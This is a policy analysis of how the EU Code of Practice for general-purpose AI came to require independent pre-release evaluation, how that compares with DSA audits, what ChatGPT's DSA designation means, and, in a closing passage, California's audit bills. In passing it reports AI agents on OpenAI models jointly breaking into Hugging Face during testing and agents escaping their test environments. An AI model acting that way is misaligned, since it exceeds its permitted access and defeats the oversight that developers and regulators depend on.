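Article 55 of the AI Act allows a developer to test its models with its own staff alone. A developer that signs the Code of Practice, however, must bring in independent evaluators before releasing a model with systemic risk, unless it can claim one of two exemptions. This duty changed with every draft between November 2024 and July 2025. The drafters also considered having outsiders check whether a company follows its own safety framework. That would have been much closer to the DSA audit, but the final Code doesn't require it.

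### Who wrote the Code and what a signature does

The AI Office selected thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting in four working groups. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety and security duties in a separate chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk. Its nine authors include Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who chaired the group on governance.

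Hundreds of people from companies, universities and civil society took part. The opening consultation drew 427 submissions, and surveys on the first two drafts drew 354 and 336. The chairs also held workshops only for the developers, and met representatives of the member states and Parliament.

The Code is "a voluntary tool", as its chairs put it in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces. A company joins by sending a signed form to the European Commission. According to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. They don't get immunity, because following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

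A signatory that skips the outside evaluator without an exemption has broken a commitment in the Code. The Commission would still have to show a breach of the Act before it could fine the company, but the company could no longer cite full compliance with the Code, which would have been its easiest defence.

### November 2024: outside testing for every model

The first draft of the Code is dated 14 November 2024 and the second 19 December (European Commission, *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2024). *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) asked signatories to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" of every model with systemic risk. The testers could be the AI Office or "appropriate third-party evaluators". They would help assess the risks and safeguards more accurately and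 give assurance to people outside the company. They might also review evidence the company had collected.

Under the first draft, companies would enable independent researchers to study a model after its release, for example by giving them access and resources and promising not to retaliate against legitimate research. In smaller roles, qualified third parties would validate key test results, especially for the most severe risks, and carry out open-ended red-teaming to find dangers nobody had thought to test for.

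The chairs wrote no exemptions into this draft, but they left much room for interpretation. The general commitment on outside assessment applied "as appropriate", and the draft did not explain how much testing was "sufficient". The chairs did not define a suitable evaluator either. They asked in the consultation how to define one and how to allow for "the current immaturity of the industry". It was also unclear whether they wanted a regulator's evaluation, an external model evaluation or either, because they named the AI Office and private evaluators in the same sentence.

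The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the AI Act did not yet provide for "such external audits". The draft did go beyond the Act, but "audit" is a misleading name for the measure The Decoder quoted, under which outsiders would test a model rather than the company's compliance with the law.

### December 2024: outside testing in defined cases

In feedback on the first draft, some groups asked the chairs for stricter rules on outside assessment, while others wanted it to be entirely voluntary. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reports developers' concerns that there were still too few evaluators for a strict mandate, that outside assessment might turn into a system of prior approval, and that it might be unnecessary and onerous.

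The chairs responded by limiting the duty to certain risks. A company would need an outside assessor for an identified systemic risk before release only if it could not provide sufficient evidence that the model added no risk beyond that of comparable models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself, for instance because the assessment required knowledge sensitive to national security.

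This was narrower than the first draft, but not necessarily weaker for the most advanced models. A developer would struggle to show that a model with new and dangerous capabilities added no risk, though it could release a close copy of an existing model without the assessor. The chairs defined similar models as those that most AI safety researchers would expect to have very similar risk profiles. Companies in doubt could ask the AI Office, but did not have to.

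#### Who counted as an assessor

The second draft also set requirements for assessors, which the first had not. Assessors needed significant expertise in the risk and, where relevant, experience in evaluating models. They also needed adequate information security and sufficient independence from the company, with safeguards such as contract terms to protect their impartiality. The AI Office could recognise assessors in advance. A company that used anyone else would have to justify its choice in its Model Report, which records a model's risk assessment and the reasons for releasing the model.

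Government bodies could act as assessors, and assessors did not have to be based in the EU. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called this openness "the right call" in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. This eased the shortage, because most of the established evaluators were in the United States and the United Kingdom.

Assessors who tested the model were to have sufficient access, information, time and resources. The developer would not retain their experiments, could not stop them from reporting their results independently, and had to promise not to retaliate, for instance by restricting their access. A developer that recorded an evaluator's test questions could train its next model to answer them well, making the test useless. These terms address that problem, which DSA auditors seldom face.

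#### The first version of the failed-search exemption

A company that needed an assessor but could not find a qualified one after searching in good faith could rely on its internal assessment. It had to start looking early, give any assessor it found timely notice, and explain in its Model Report why it had no outside assessment.

This was the chairs' answer to the complaint about the shortage. The fear of prior approval had some basis, because the first draft would have had companies send their reports to the AI Office before the release decision. In response, the chairs made the Model Report due only when the company released the model. They also stressed that a company need not follow an assessor's recommendations. If it disagreed with a recommendation or conclusion, it had to say so in the Model Report.

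That last rule resembles the DSA's requirement that a platform justify each refusal of an auditor's recommendation. But the chairs explained it as reassurance for developers, who would remain "free to disagree". Unlike the DSA, their rule set no deadline for a reply and did not require a company to describe alternative measures. The resemblance is also general, since a company might be expected under almost any reporting rule to explain why it rejected advice it had paid for.

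#### Researchers after release

The second draft provided for a "safe harbour" after a model's release, which would protect outside researchers from legal or financial consequences if they acted in good faith and kept to agreed rules. Its suggested performance indicators included giving researchers access within 30 days of a formal request and allowing them to publish after a 60-day notification period. A developer could also provide access by releasing its model under an open-source licence.

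According to the chairs, few respondents had objected to the corresponding measure in the first draft. Industry objected to the more detailed version, arguing that "non-restrictive" access went far beyond current practice, in which companies gave selected assessors access under strict conditions. It wanted the Code to accept other methods, such as bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. Who selects the testers matters for independence, because a developer that selects all of them can avoid the ones it expects to be difficult.

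### March 2025: the burden moves back to the developer

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) restored outside assessment as the default. Companies would obtain "independent external systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations" before placing a model on the market, unless they could deem it "sufficiently safe". After release, they would facilitate exploratory assessments by outsiders.

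The March draft required a company to use an outside evaluator unless it could establish that the model was safe enough, whereas the December draft had required one only if a risk met one of the two conditions. The main commitment also no longer made the duty depend on a lack of in-house expertise, which the largest developers would rarely have admitted to.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which had called for much stricter outside checks during the negotiations on the Act, thought the third draft was "considerably diluted" overall compared with the first. But it welcomed the new rule because it would make it harder for developers to exclude themselves from independent assessment. The chairs had narrowed the range of risks covered and cut back other protections, but strengthened this duty.

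During the last round of drafting, interface, a European think tank on technology policy, asked for outside assessment by default, with a single exemption for companies that had searched for four weeks without finding a qualified assessor. It also wanted the AI Office to supervise assessors and run an accreditation scheme. Interface agreed with industry that the market for evaluators was young, but saw this as a reason to require outside assessment. It argued that new firms would enter the market only if they were certain of demand, so without a requirement the market might take a long time to mature.

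### The final text, applied to one model

Appendix 3.5 of the safety chapter in the Code of 10 July 2025 covers outside testing before release. According to the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company is exempt if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code, or that it was unable to appoint a qualified evaluator. The drafters thus kept the March draft's default of outside testing, and exempted companies whose search for an evaluator fails, much as the December draft did.

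They also narrowed the external evaluator's task. The commitment in the third draft covered "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations", but the final text requires only model evaluations. A full risk assessment also covers how likely and severe the harm would be, and whether the risk is acceptable. Under the final Code, the company can make those judgements without outside evaluators.

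Suppose a signatory has released a model called Alder, has filed a Model Report on it, and now wants to release a more capable successor, Birch.

#### Is Birch similarly safe?

The company starts with the four risks that every signatory has to consider by default. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists them as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company may compare Birch with a reference model whose risks it has already assessed and found acceptable. It must know the reference model well enough to make the comparison, so it will usually choose one of its own.

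Under the chapter by Samwald and colleagues, Birch counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk if three conditions hold. The company must not foresee any materially different way the harm could occur. Birch must not score more than negligibly higher than Alder on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks. The models must also have no known differences, such as in architecture or safeguards, that could be expected to increase the risk.

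Birch might match Alder on questions about weapons and on tests of manipulation, but find many more software vulnerabilities and work for much longer without supervision. It would then qualify for the exemption on the first two risks but not on cyberattacks or loss of control, for which the company would need an outside evaluator.

The exemption suits minor updates and is difficult to use for a model that advances the state of the art. But the company applies the test itself, and the result depends heavily on which benchmarks it chooses. If both models score near the maximum on a benchmark, it can't show that one has become more dangerous. The requirement for up-to-date benchmarks should exclude such tests, as long as someone checks that the company follows it. Small differences could also add up. If Birch later becomes the reference for a third model, and that model for a fourth, each comparison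 might look harmless even though the fourth is clearly riskier than Alder.

#### What if nobody qualified can do the work?

The company now looks for evaluators with expertise in each risk, experience in testing models and adequate information security. Evaluators who need to see its commercial secrets must agree to protect them. The company has to start looking early, and the Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a sufficient effort. This equals the four weeks that interface had asked for. The drafters may have adopted its proposal, but four weeks is also an ordinary length for such a call.

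If a cybersecurity firm accepts but no qualified evaluator is available for loss of control, the company may release Birch without an outside evaluation of the loss-of-control risk. It must still evaluate that risk itself, because the exemption covers only outside evaluation.

This exemption is easier to abuse than the other one. The company decides what fee to offer, how much time to allow and what contract terms to demand, and a good evaluator may turn down a bad offer. The AI Office could ask to see the call for evaluators and the correspondence. Otherwise, it could not tell whether qualified evaluators were scarce or had rejected poor terms.

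#### What the evaluator, the AI Office and the public receive

The company must give the cybersecurity firm adequate access to Birch, along with adequate information, time and other resources. It may not store or analyse the firm's test inputs and outputs without the firm's permission. Because the firm is there to test the model, the chapter does not give it a general right to question staff, enter premises or inspect the company's controls, as a DSA auditor can.

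The company sends its Model Report to the AI Office by the time it releases Birch. It includes any available report from the evaluator and explains why no outsider evaluated the risk of losing control. The AI Office does not have to approve the release, and the evaluator cannot block it.

The public sees less. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies should publish high-level summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports when needed to reduce risks, with an exception for models that are similarly safe or safer. Birch does not fully qualify for the exception, so the company would probably have to publish a summary. It would not have to publish the evaluator's full report.

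Once Birch is on the market, the company must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to Birch's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may provide this access through a programming interface or on its own premises. A model that is similarly safe or safer is also exempt from this requirement.

### Checking the company against its own framework

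Every signatory must write a safety and security framework that sets out how it will assess and reduce its models' systemic risks. An outside evaluator who examines only the model may never learn whether the company has followed the framework.

In the first draft, companies would check once a year whether their framework was adequate and whether they were following it, and present the result to their board. The chairs mentioned that independent experts might also review the framework and each model's report, but only as one possible form of outside assessment.

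The chairs went furthest in the second draft. Companies would assess the adequacy of their framework at least every six months, and their adherence to it six months after releasing a model. Adherence included whether the company had put the promised safeguards in place after release. Company staff or outsiders could do the assessments, but the chairs listed as a "potential" indicator of success that "an external auditor provides an adherence or adequacy assessment with a positive result". They also encouraged companies to have outsiders assess their frameworks and Model Reports as a whole.

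An external assessment of adherence would have been a compliance audit against the company's own framework, the kind of audit that Illinois later made mandatory. But the indicator was only provisional, and because it said "adherence or adequacy", a review of the framework's quality alone would have satisfied it. The chairs set no standard of evidence, no rules on the auditor's fees and no duty to publish the result.

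In the third draft, the chairs removed all performance indicators from the Code, including the one that mentioned an external auditor, and said they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. They gave no specific reason for removing the auditor, so its removal is not evidence that they had considered a compliance audit and rejected it. The main commitment on assessing the framework also referred only to adequacy.

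The requirement to assess adherence returned in the final Code in July. A signatory must assess both the adequacy of its framework and its adherence to it at least once every 12 months after releasing a model, or sooner if it has reason to think that either has been undermined. It must identify any failures to follow the framework and work out how to correct them. It can do all of this internally. Elsewhere, the chapter calls for outside assurance to the company's supervisory body "as appropriate", which again leaves the choice to the company.

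The two duties therefore developed in different directions. Testing by outsiders began as a broad but vague duty, became conditional in December, and returned as the default in March. Outside review of adherence was optional in November. The December draft added an external auditor in a provisional indicator, and the March draft removed that indicator.

### References to the DSA

The chairs cited the DSA once in the first draft, in the copyright section. They used its definition of an online search engine in a rule about websites that block AI developers from collecting their content, and kept that definition in the second draft.

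The second draft refers to the Digital Services Act once more, in the part on responsibilities within the company. The chairs adopted the term "management body" and explained that it followed established usage, "for example in the Digital Services Act Article 41". That article requires very large platforms to have an internal compliance function, whose officers organise and supervise the Article 37 audit, among other tasks. So at least one drafter had probably read a provision that refers directly to the audit, but the chairs took only a term from it that also appears in many other EU laws.

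Neither draft mentions Article 37 or the delegated regulation. The main commitments in the third draft do not refer to the DSA, and neither does Appendix 3.5 of the final Code. The chairs' summaries of the consultation in the second draft include many arguments about outside assessors, but none based on experience with DSA audits. Interface's proposal for accredited assessors would have departed from the DSA, which does not license auditors.

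The drafts do not use the DSA's distinctive vocabulary either. The closest match is the external auditor's "positive result" in the second draft, but "positive" is an ordinary word for a favourable finding.

Some of the audit reports could have influenced the second draft, which came out about three weeks after the Commission told the first 19 designated services to publish them. But the drafters explained the expanded checks on frameworks as a response to requests for more detail on scope, methods and timing, and did not mention the reports.

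#### Other likely models

The chairs did name other sources. In the first draft, they listed the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI, the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that leading developers made in Seoul in May 2024. In the second, they cited the eighth Seoul commitment when addressing the role of outsiders in decisions about releasing a model. Under that commitment, companies explain how, if at all, outsiders are involved in assessing risks, the adequacy of the company's safety framework and the company's adherence to it.

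"Adequacy" and "adherence" are also the two parts of the Code's framework assessment. The pairing is distinctive, and the chairs cited the document that uses it. This is much stronger evidence of borrowing than anything connecting the Code to Article 37.

The second draft refers to the Institute of Internal Auditors' "Three Lines" model for the company's internal organisation. The model separates the managers who take risks, the specialists who oversee them, and the internal auditors who report to the board. This corporate auditing tradition could easily have suggested an external auditor as well.

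The Code of Practice on Disinformation provides a weaker connection to the DSA audit. The chairs cited it in the first two drafts as an example of the EU codes that informed their work. It later became a code of conduct under the DSA, so the Article 37 audit came to cover platforms' commitments under it. The third draft's list of influences no longer includes EU codes. The chairs may have learned from the disinformation code how to write commitments that a regulator can monitor, but they did not say they had taken an auditing rule from it.

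### The dispute over late removals

In July 2025, members of the European Parliament objected that the drafters had removed or weakened important provisions at a late stage, including those on public transparency. The drafts partly support this objection. The November 2024 draft would have required companies to publish their frameworks and their reports on each model, with redactions only for information that would increase systemic risk or reveal sensitive commercial details. Developers complained that publishing the reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act. In December, the chairs eased the rules on redaction and accepted the shorter "system cards" that many companies already release with their models.

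The duty to publish was already much weaker by March, when the third draft required companies to publish information only where necessary to assess and reduce systemic risks. The final text keeps this condition, limits publication to summaries, and adds an exemption for models that are similarly safe or safer.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that AI stakeholders had helped to design the final Code and that it was "aligned with their needs". That is a fair account of the process, but it doesn't answer the objection, since the developers were among the stakeholders who had asked for less publication. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* offers a better reply. It points out that companies must still publish summaries of their risk assessment results and the safeguards they have put in place.

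The last round mattered less for outside evaluation than the earlier ones. The duty to bring in evaluators remained, though with a narrower task, and the external auditor had already been removed in March. The loss of transparency still affects outside evaluation, because if a company publishes only a summary, readers may be unable to tell how much access an evaluator had or whether the company has presented the findings fairly.

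### Signatories and practice

More than twenty companies had signed the Code by early August 2025, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it accepted the rules on outside evaluators but not those on copyright and transparency. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Most leading Western developers had therefore accepted Appendix 3.5, while Meta could still show compliance in another way.

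Several of them were already using outside evaluators. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, reports tests by METR, which studies how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and by Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September, describes work by Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In November, Google named Apollo and the Institute among the outside testers of Gemini 3.

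These disclosures show that outside evaluation before release was feasible for the largest developers in 2025, which weakens the argument that the market was too immature. They also show how few evaluators there were, since the same names appear across competing companies. An evaluator with few possible clients may hesitate to offend one of them. A government institute has less reason to worry about losing a client, but it still depends on the developer for early access.

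The Code requires a Model Report, which is a different document from a system card. From the card alone, a reader often can't tell whether outside evaluators covered every risk that required external evaluation, or whether the company relied on an exemption for the rest. Some of these companies had worked with outside testers before the Code existed, so the Code may not have caused the tests.

The AI Office promised that, during the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Its enforcement powers, including evaluations under Article 92, have applied since August 2026. But the Office receives the Model Reports in confidence. If it questions a company's claim that a model is similarly safe, or asks for proof of a failed search, the public may learn of it only if the Office or the company discloses it.

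### The nine features in the final Code

The table compares the outside evaluation in the final safety chapter with the audit in Article 37 of the DSA.

| Feature | Code of Practice | Compared with Article 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Who hires and pays | The developer appoints the evaluator and provides the resources for the work; no licence | Kept in outline |
| What is reviewed | The model, for each systemic risk without an exemption; the company may assess its adherence to its framework internally | Changed: model evaluation in place of a compliance audit |
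| Independence | The evaluator must be independent; no 12-month rule, ten-year limit or ban on contingent fees | Changed: less detailed |
| Access | Adequate access to the model and information; no general right to enter premises or question staff | Changed |
| Method and assurance | Rigorous, state-of-the-art evaluations; no required level of assurance | Changed |
| Form of the verdict | No graded opinion | Absent |
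| Duty to respond | No separate reply to each recommendation | Absent |
| Publication | A summary of the Model Report where needed to assess or reduce risk; none for a similarly safe model | Changed: much weaker |
| Sanctions | Fines only for breaches of the AI Act, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; none specifically for evaluators | Changed |

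## The DSA audit applied directly to ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI already has to bring in outside evaluators under the Code of Practice, and it must now also hire an Article 37 auditor, as the companies behind Facebook and X do. The DSA audit therefore applies to ChatGPT directly, whether or not lawmakers borrowed from it elsewhere. It is still unclear how much of a frontier developer's work such an audit can cover.

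According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox had each declared at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that OpenAI had declared 120.4 million ChatGPT users in October 2025 and about 159 million in April 2026, while the Commission was still assessing the case. The April figure, more exactly 159.1 million, is about three and a half times the 45 million threshold. It counts only people who used ChatGPT's search function, which looks things up on the web, so the total number of ChatGPT users in the EU must be higher.

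### Is a chatbot a search engine?

The Commission took ten months to decide because of the DSA's definition of an online search engine, not because of ChatGPT's user numbers. Article 3(j) defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users enter queries to search, in principle, all websites, and that returns results "in any format". A conventional search engine returns links, while ChatGPT writes an answer and sometimes links to its sources.

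Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (February 2026) argued for designating ChatGPT on the grounds that the definition should depend on what a service does for its users. An unnamed Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* said ChatGPT is like a search engine because it can send a user to a website on request. The European Commission reasoned in its press release that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as an online search engine because it responds to prompts "including by searching the web".

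The main difficulty, which Marco Bassini of Tilburg University sets out in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, is that the DSA covers only intermediaries. The law treats an intermediary as essentially neutral towards content that other people produce, but most of what a chatbot writes is its provider's own output. Bassini accepts that a summary could count as a result, because the definition is neutral about the form of the results. He adds that generative AI was not yet an important source of information in 2022, when the EU adopted the DSA's categories.

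Recital 119 of the AI Act largely resolves that last point. The legislature wrote there in 2024 that AI systems may be used to provide online search engines, and gave the example of a chatbot that searches, in principle, all websites and combines the results with its existing knowledge in a single answer. This closely describes ChatGPT's search function. A recital in one regulation can't change a definition in another, but it is good evidence of how the same legislature understood its own term. Under the recital, however, a chatbot counts as a search engine only "to the extent that" it performs such searches.

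### How much of ChatGPT the designation covers

Many conversations with ChatGPT involve no web search. Someone may ask it to rewrite a letter, debug a program or talk through a bad day, and the model answers from its training. MLex reported that members of the European Parliament asked the Commission whether search and conversation were one service or two, and whether treating them as two would leave regulatory gaps.

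The fullest account is Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). Both work at AWO, a Brussels agency that advises on technology policy, and had explored how to bring ChatGPT under the DSA three years earlier. In their reading, the Commission calls ChatGPT "hybrid" because the chat interface does not necessarily search the web, and the decision does not appear to separate the chat and search functions. They compare this with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging service, so a designation can name a whole product and still cover only part of it.

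Vermeulen and Lemoine then give two arguments for extending the assessment beyond ChatGPT's search function. Article 34 requires a company to assess risks from the design or functioning of its service "and its related systems", and they think a case can be made that the chat function is itself a related system. If that fails, they argue, OpenAI must still examine how the underlying model affects search, because the model's training data and the way it ranks and cites sources shape the answers people get. This second argument is much safer but narrower, because it covers the model wherever it influences a search answer but not conversations in which no search takes place.

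Suppose a voter asks ChatGPT when the polls close. If it searches the web, picks an outdated page and gives the wrong time, the error clearly belongs in OpenAI's assessment of risks to elections. If it gives the same wrong time without searching, the harm to the voter is the same, but OpenAI could argue that the search engine wasn't involved. The assessment would have to cover this error only if the "related system" argument succeeded or ChatGPT were treated as one service.

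The Commission has left the point open. It wrote in the press release that it gains powers to investigate the functionalities behind the designated services and, "where applicable, any related system", but did not name one.

X shows what can happen while "related system" is undefined. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, the chatbot built into the platform, as a potential risk. Meanwhile, users had been able to use Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X should have included it in the assessments. She wants the Commission to use its investigation of X to define the term, which would also settle much of the argument about ChatGPT.

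### OpenAI's calendar

OpenAI has the usual four months to comply. The main dates below assume that it received the notice on the day of the announcement.

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | The duties begin to apply, the first risk assessment is due and the first audited period starts |
| 31 December 2027 | Latest date for the first audit report; a second risk assessment is due by about the same time |
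| End of January 2028 | Latest date for the audit implementation report, one month after OpenAI receives the auditor's recommendations |
| End of March 2028 | Latest date for publishing the audit, the implementation report and the risk assessment |

The Commission gives the first deadline as "by January 2027". OpenAI has to send its risk assessment to the Commission once it is complete, but may delay publishing it until the audit is due to be published. The public may therefore not see the assessment until March 2028, fifteen months after OpenAI had to finish it.

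A yearly cycle suits a service that changes slowly, but the DSA also requires a new assessment before a company deploys a function likely to have a critical impact on systemic risks. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* predicts that this requirement will matter more for generative AI than for older services, because models and features change quickly and there is little guidance. OpenAI will have to decide whether a new model behind ChatGPT counts as such a function. The auditor can question that decision, but perhaps only months after the release. Under the Code, by contrast, outside evaluators must test a model before release unless an exemption applies.

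### What the auditor will examine

The auditor will work through the DSA duties that apply to a search engine of this size. Much of this will be ordinary compliance work, such as checking whether OpenAI has a compliance function, publishes its transparency reports and gives vetted researchers the data they are entitled to.

Two duties are harder to apply to a chatbot. The public archive of advertisements will have to cover ChatGPT, where OpenAI began showing advertisements across Europe shortly before the designation. According to Slaughter and May, OpenAI has stated that these are clearly labelled, are separate from the answers and do not influence them. An auditor could test the last claim by comparing answers to the same questions with and without advertising. The duty to offer an option without profiling applies only to recommender systems, and Il Sole 24 Ore notes that it is unclear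 when a chatbot contains one. If an answer adapted to a user's earlier conversations counts as a recommendation, OpenAI may have to offer a version of ChatGPT that ignores those conversations.

The auditor will also have to judge OpenAI's assessment of systemic risks. Under Article 34, these include illegal content, harm to elections, and threats to public security and to people's physical and mental well-being. The article also covers media pluralism, so Vermeulen and Lemoine expect OpenAI to assess how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects the visibility of news publishers.

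OpenAI can look at other companies' 2026 risk reports. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes generative AI as now part of how companies assess risk across all harms. Google added risks from people using AI to think about suicide and self-harm, and from unhealthy relationships with chatbots. An auditor can also reject a company's reasoning. Pornhub argued that site-wide age checks would push users towards less safe sites, but its auditor, FTI Consulting, disagreed and rated it non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year running.

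OpenAI's auditor will face a similar test if the company leaves ordinary chat out of its risk assessment. The auditor has to judge whether OpenAI identified its risks appropriately, and can hardly do that without taking a view on what the service is.

Some of OpenAI's work falls outside the audit under any interpretation of its scope. The auditor has no reason to examine a model that OpenAI has trained but not released, or one used only internally. The designation of ChatGPT also does not cover products that other companies build on OpenAI's models. The auditor may need to see how a model behaves in ChatGPT, but does not have to find out everything the model can do.

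### Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

Article 34 mentions none of these three risks, which every signatory of the Code has to consider. Each is covered only if it fits one of the article's listed categories and stems from the service, its related systems or the way people use them.

Of the risks posed by frontier AI, help with making weapons fits Article 34 best. If ChatGPT helped someone make a biological weapon, it would clearly endanger public security and public health, and the article expressly covers risks from how a service is used. The instructions might also be illegal content, although it is debatable whether a reply that only one person sees has been "disseminated". An auditor could therefore ask whether OpenAI assessed this risk and whether ChatGPT reliably refuses such requests. If it does, the auditor has little need to test what the model could do without those refusals,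 whereas an evaluator under the Code would also want to know this, because safeguards can fail.

The DSA audit only partly covers cyberattacks. A user who gets ChatGPT to write malicious software is misusing the service, and an attack on a hospital or a power grid would threaten public security. It is less clear that theft from a single company would. And a developer's riskiest cyber capabilities may be in a product other than ChatGPT, or in a model that only selected customers can use.

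The DSA audit is least suited to loss of control, as an incident in July 2026 shows. About 700 AI agents running on OpenAI models jointly broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing them. The incident did not stem from the designated service, since nobody was using ChatGPT to search for anything, so an Article 37 auditor could correctly have given ChatGPT a positive opinion that same month. Article 34 might apply if an agent inside ChatGPT acted against its user's instructions on a large scale, but only because of the resulting damage, for instance to public security.

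The Code's fourth default risk, harmful manipulation, overlaps much more with the DSA, which covers elections, civic discourse and mental well-being. An auditor and a model evaluator might well examine the same behaviour for this risk.

### Where the DSA meets the AI Act

According to Recital 118 of the AI Act, a model embedded in a designated service is subject to the DSA's risk-management framework. The corresponding duties in the AI Act should therefore be presumed fulfilled, unless significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover emerge and are identified in the model.

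OpenAI would gain little by trying to use this presumption to replace its duties under Article 55 with its DSA assessment and audit. The presumption covers only "corresponding" duties, and the DSA has no counterpart to the AI Act's rules on protecting a model against theft or reporting serious incidents. It also does not apply to risks the DSA does not cover, of which loss of control is the clearest example. OpenAI also supplies its models to other companies, whose products are not part of ChatGPT. The presumption appears in no article of the AI Act, so it can guide interpretation but does not itself create an exemption.

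The two laws overlap most plausibly on risks such as disinformation, where both require a company to assess and reduce much the same harm. For other risks, Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* says OpenAI's two sets of duties "do not map neatly" onto each other.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed that the AI Office supervise AI systems that are, or are part of, a service designated under the DSA. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Under one of its recitals, assessment of these systems would start with the risk assessment, mitigation measures and audit required by Articles 34, 35 and 37 of the DSA. The AI Office could still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

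The recital is a rare direct reference to the DSA audit in a proposal for AI legislation. But the Commission used the existing audit and did not copy its design into the AI Act. The recital is evidence of what the Commission wanted in 2025, not of what Parliament and the Council adopted in 2026. Even under the Commission's wording, an auditor would not have to judge whether ChatGPT complies with the AI Act. Officials would start from a report written for another purpose, which might contain nothing useful about loss of control.

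### Since the designation

After the designation, OpenAI said it was preparing to meet the additional requirements, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). It does not appear to have challenged the decision in court. The deadline for doing so, normally two months and ten days after notification, would have been around 10 November 2026, but new cases can take some weeks to become public.

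A challenge would have been difficult. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-367/23* (2025) records that in November 2025 the EU's General Court dismissed Amazon's action against the designation of its store. Amazon had mainly argued that the rules violated its fundamental rights, so the judgment does not settle whether a chatbot is a search engine. OpenAI's own conduct would have counted against it on that question, because Vermeulen and Lemoine note that its DSA transparency reports have treated ChatGPT as subject to the general rules for search engines since 2024.

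ChatGPT search has kept growing in the EU, and OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* now gives an average of 185.6 million monthly users there for the six months to 30 September 2026. The Commission can end a designation only after a service has stayed below 45 million monthly users for a full year, so a fall in users is unlikely to end ChatGPT's audit requirement.

The Commission used the AI Act when it asked about frontier risks that autumn. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the AI Office had asked the largest companies how they used external experts to test their models and how they monitored the models after release, and that it was analysing their answers. In early November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped their test environments, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes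 com IA* (2026) reported. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports, but that these gave no overall picture and the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

She also described testing by external experts as an obligation under the AI Act for very capable models, but that obligation comes from the Code, not the Act. For a developer that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, the Commission would have to show that the developer's internal testing was inadequate and could not simply object that no outsider took part.

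## California's mandatory audit clauses: SB 1047 and SB 53

The EU's Code of Practice lets a company judge for itself whether it has followed its own safety framework. California twice came close to requiring an outside auditor to make that judgment. In August 2024 its legislature passed Senate Bill (SB) 1047, which would have required an annual audit, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In July 2025 an Assembly committee added an annual audit requirement to the successor bill, SB 53, but the legislature removed the requirement before Newsom signed the bill that September. Illinois later enacted a similarly worded audit clause.

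### What the SB 1047 auditor would have checked

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. SB 1047 was meant to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It applied mainly to AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million.

Section 22603 of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version sent to the governor, set out the developer's duties. Before training a model, the developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

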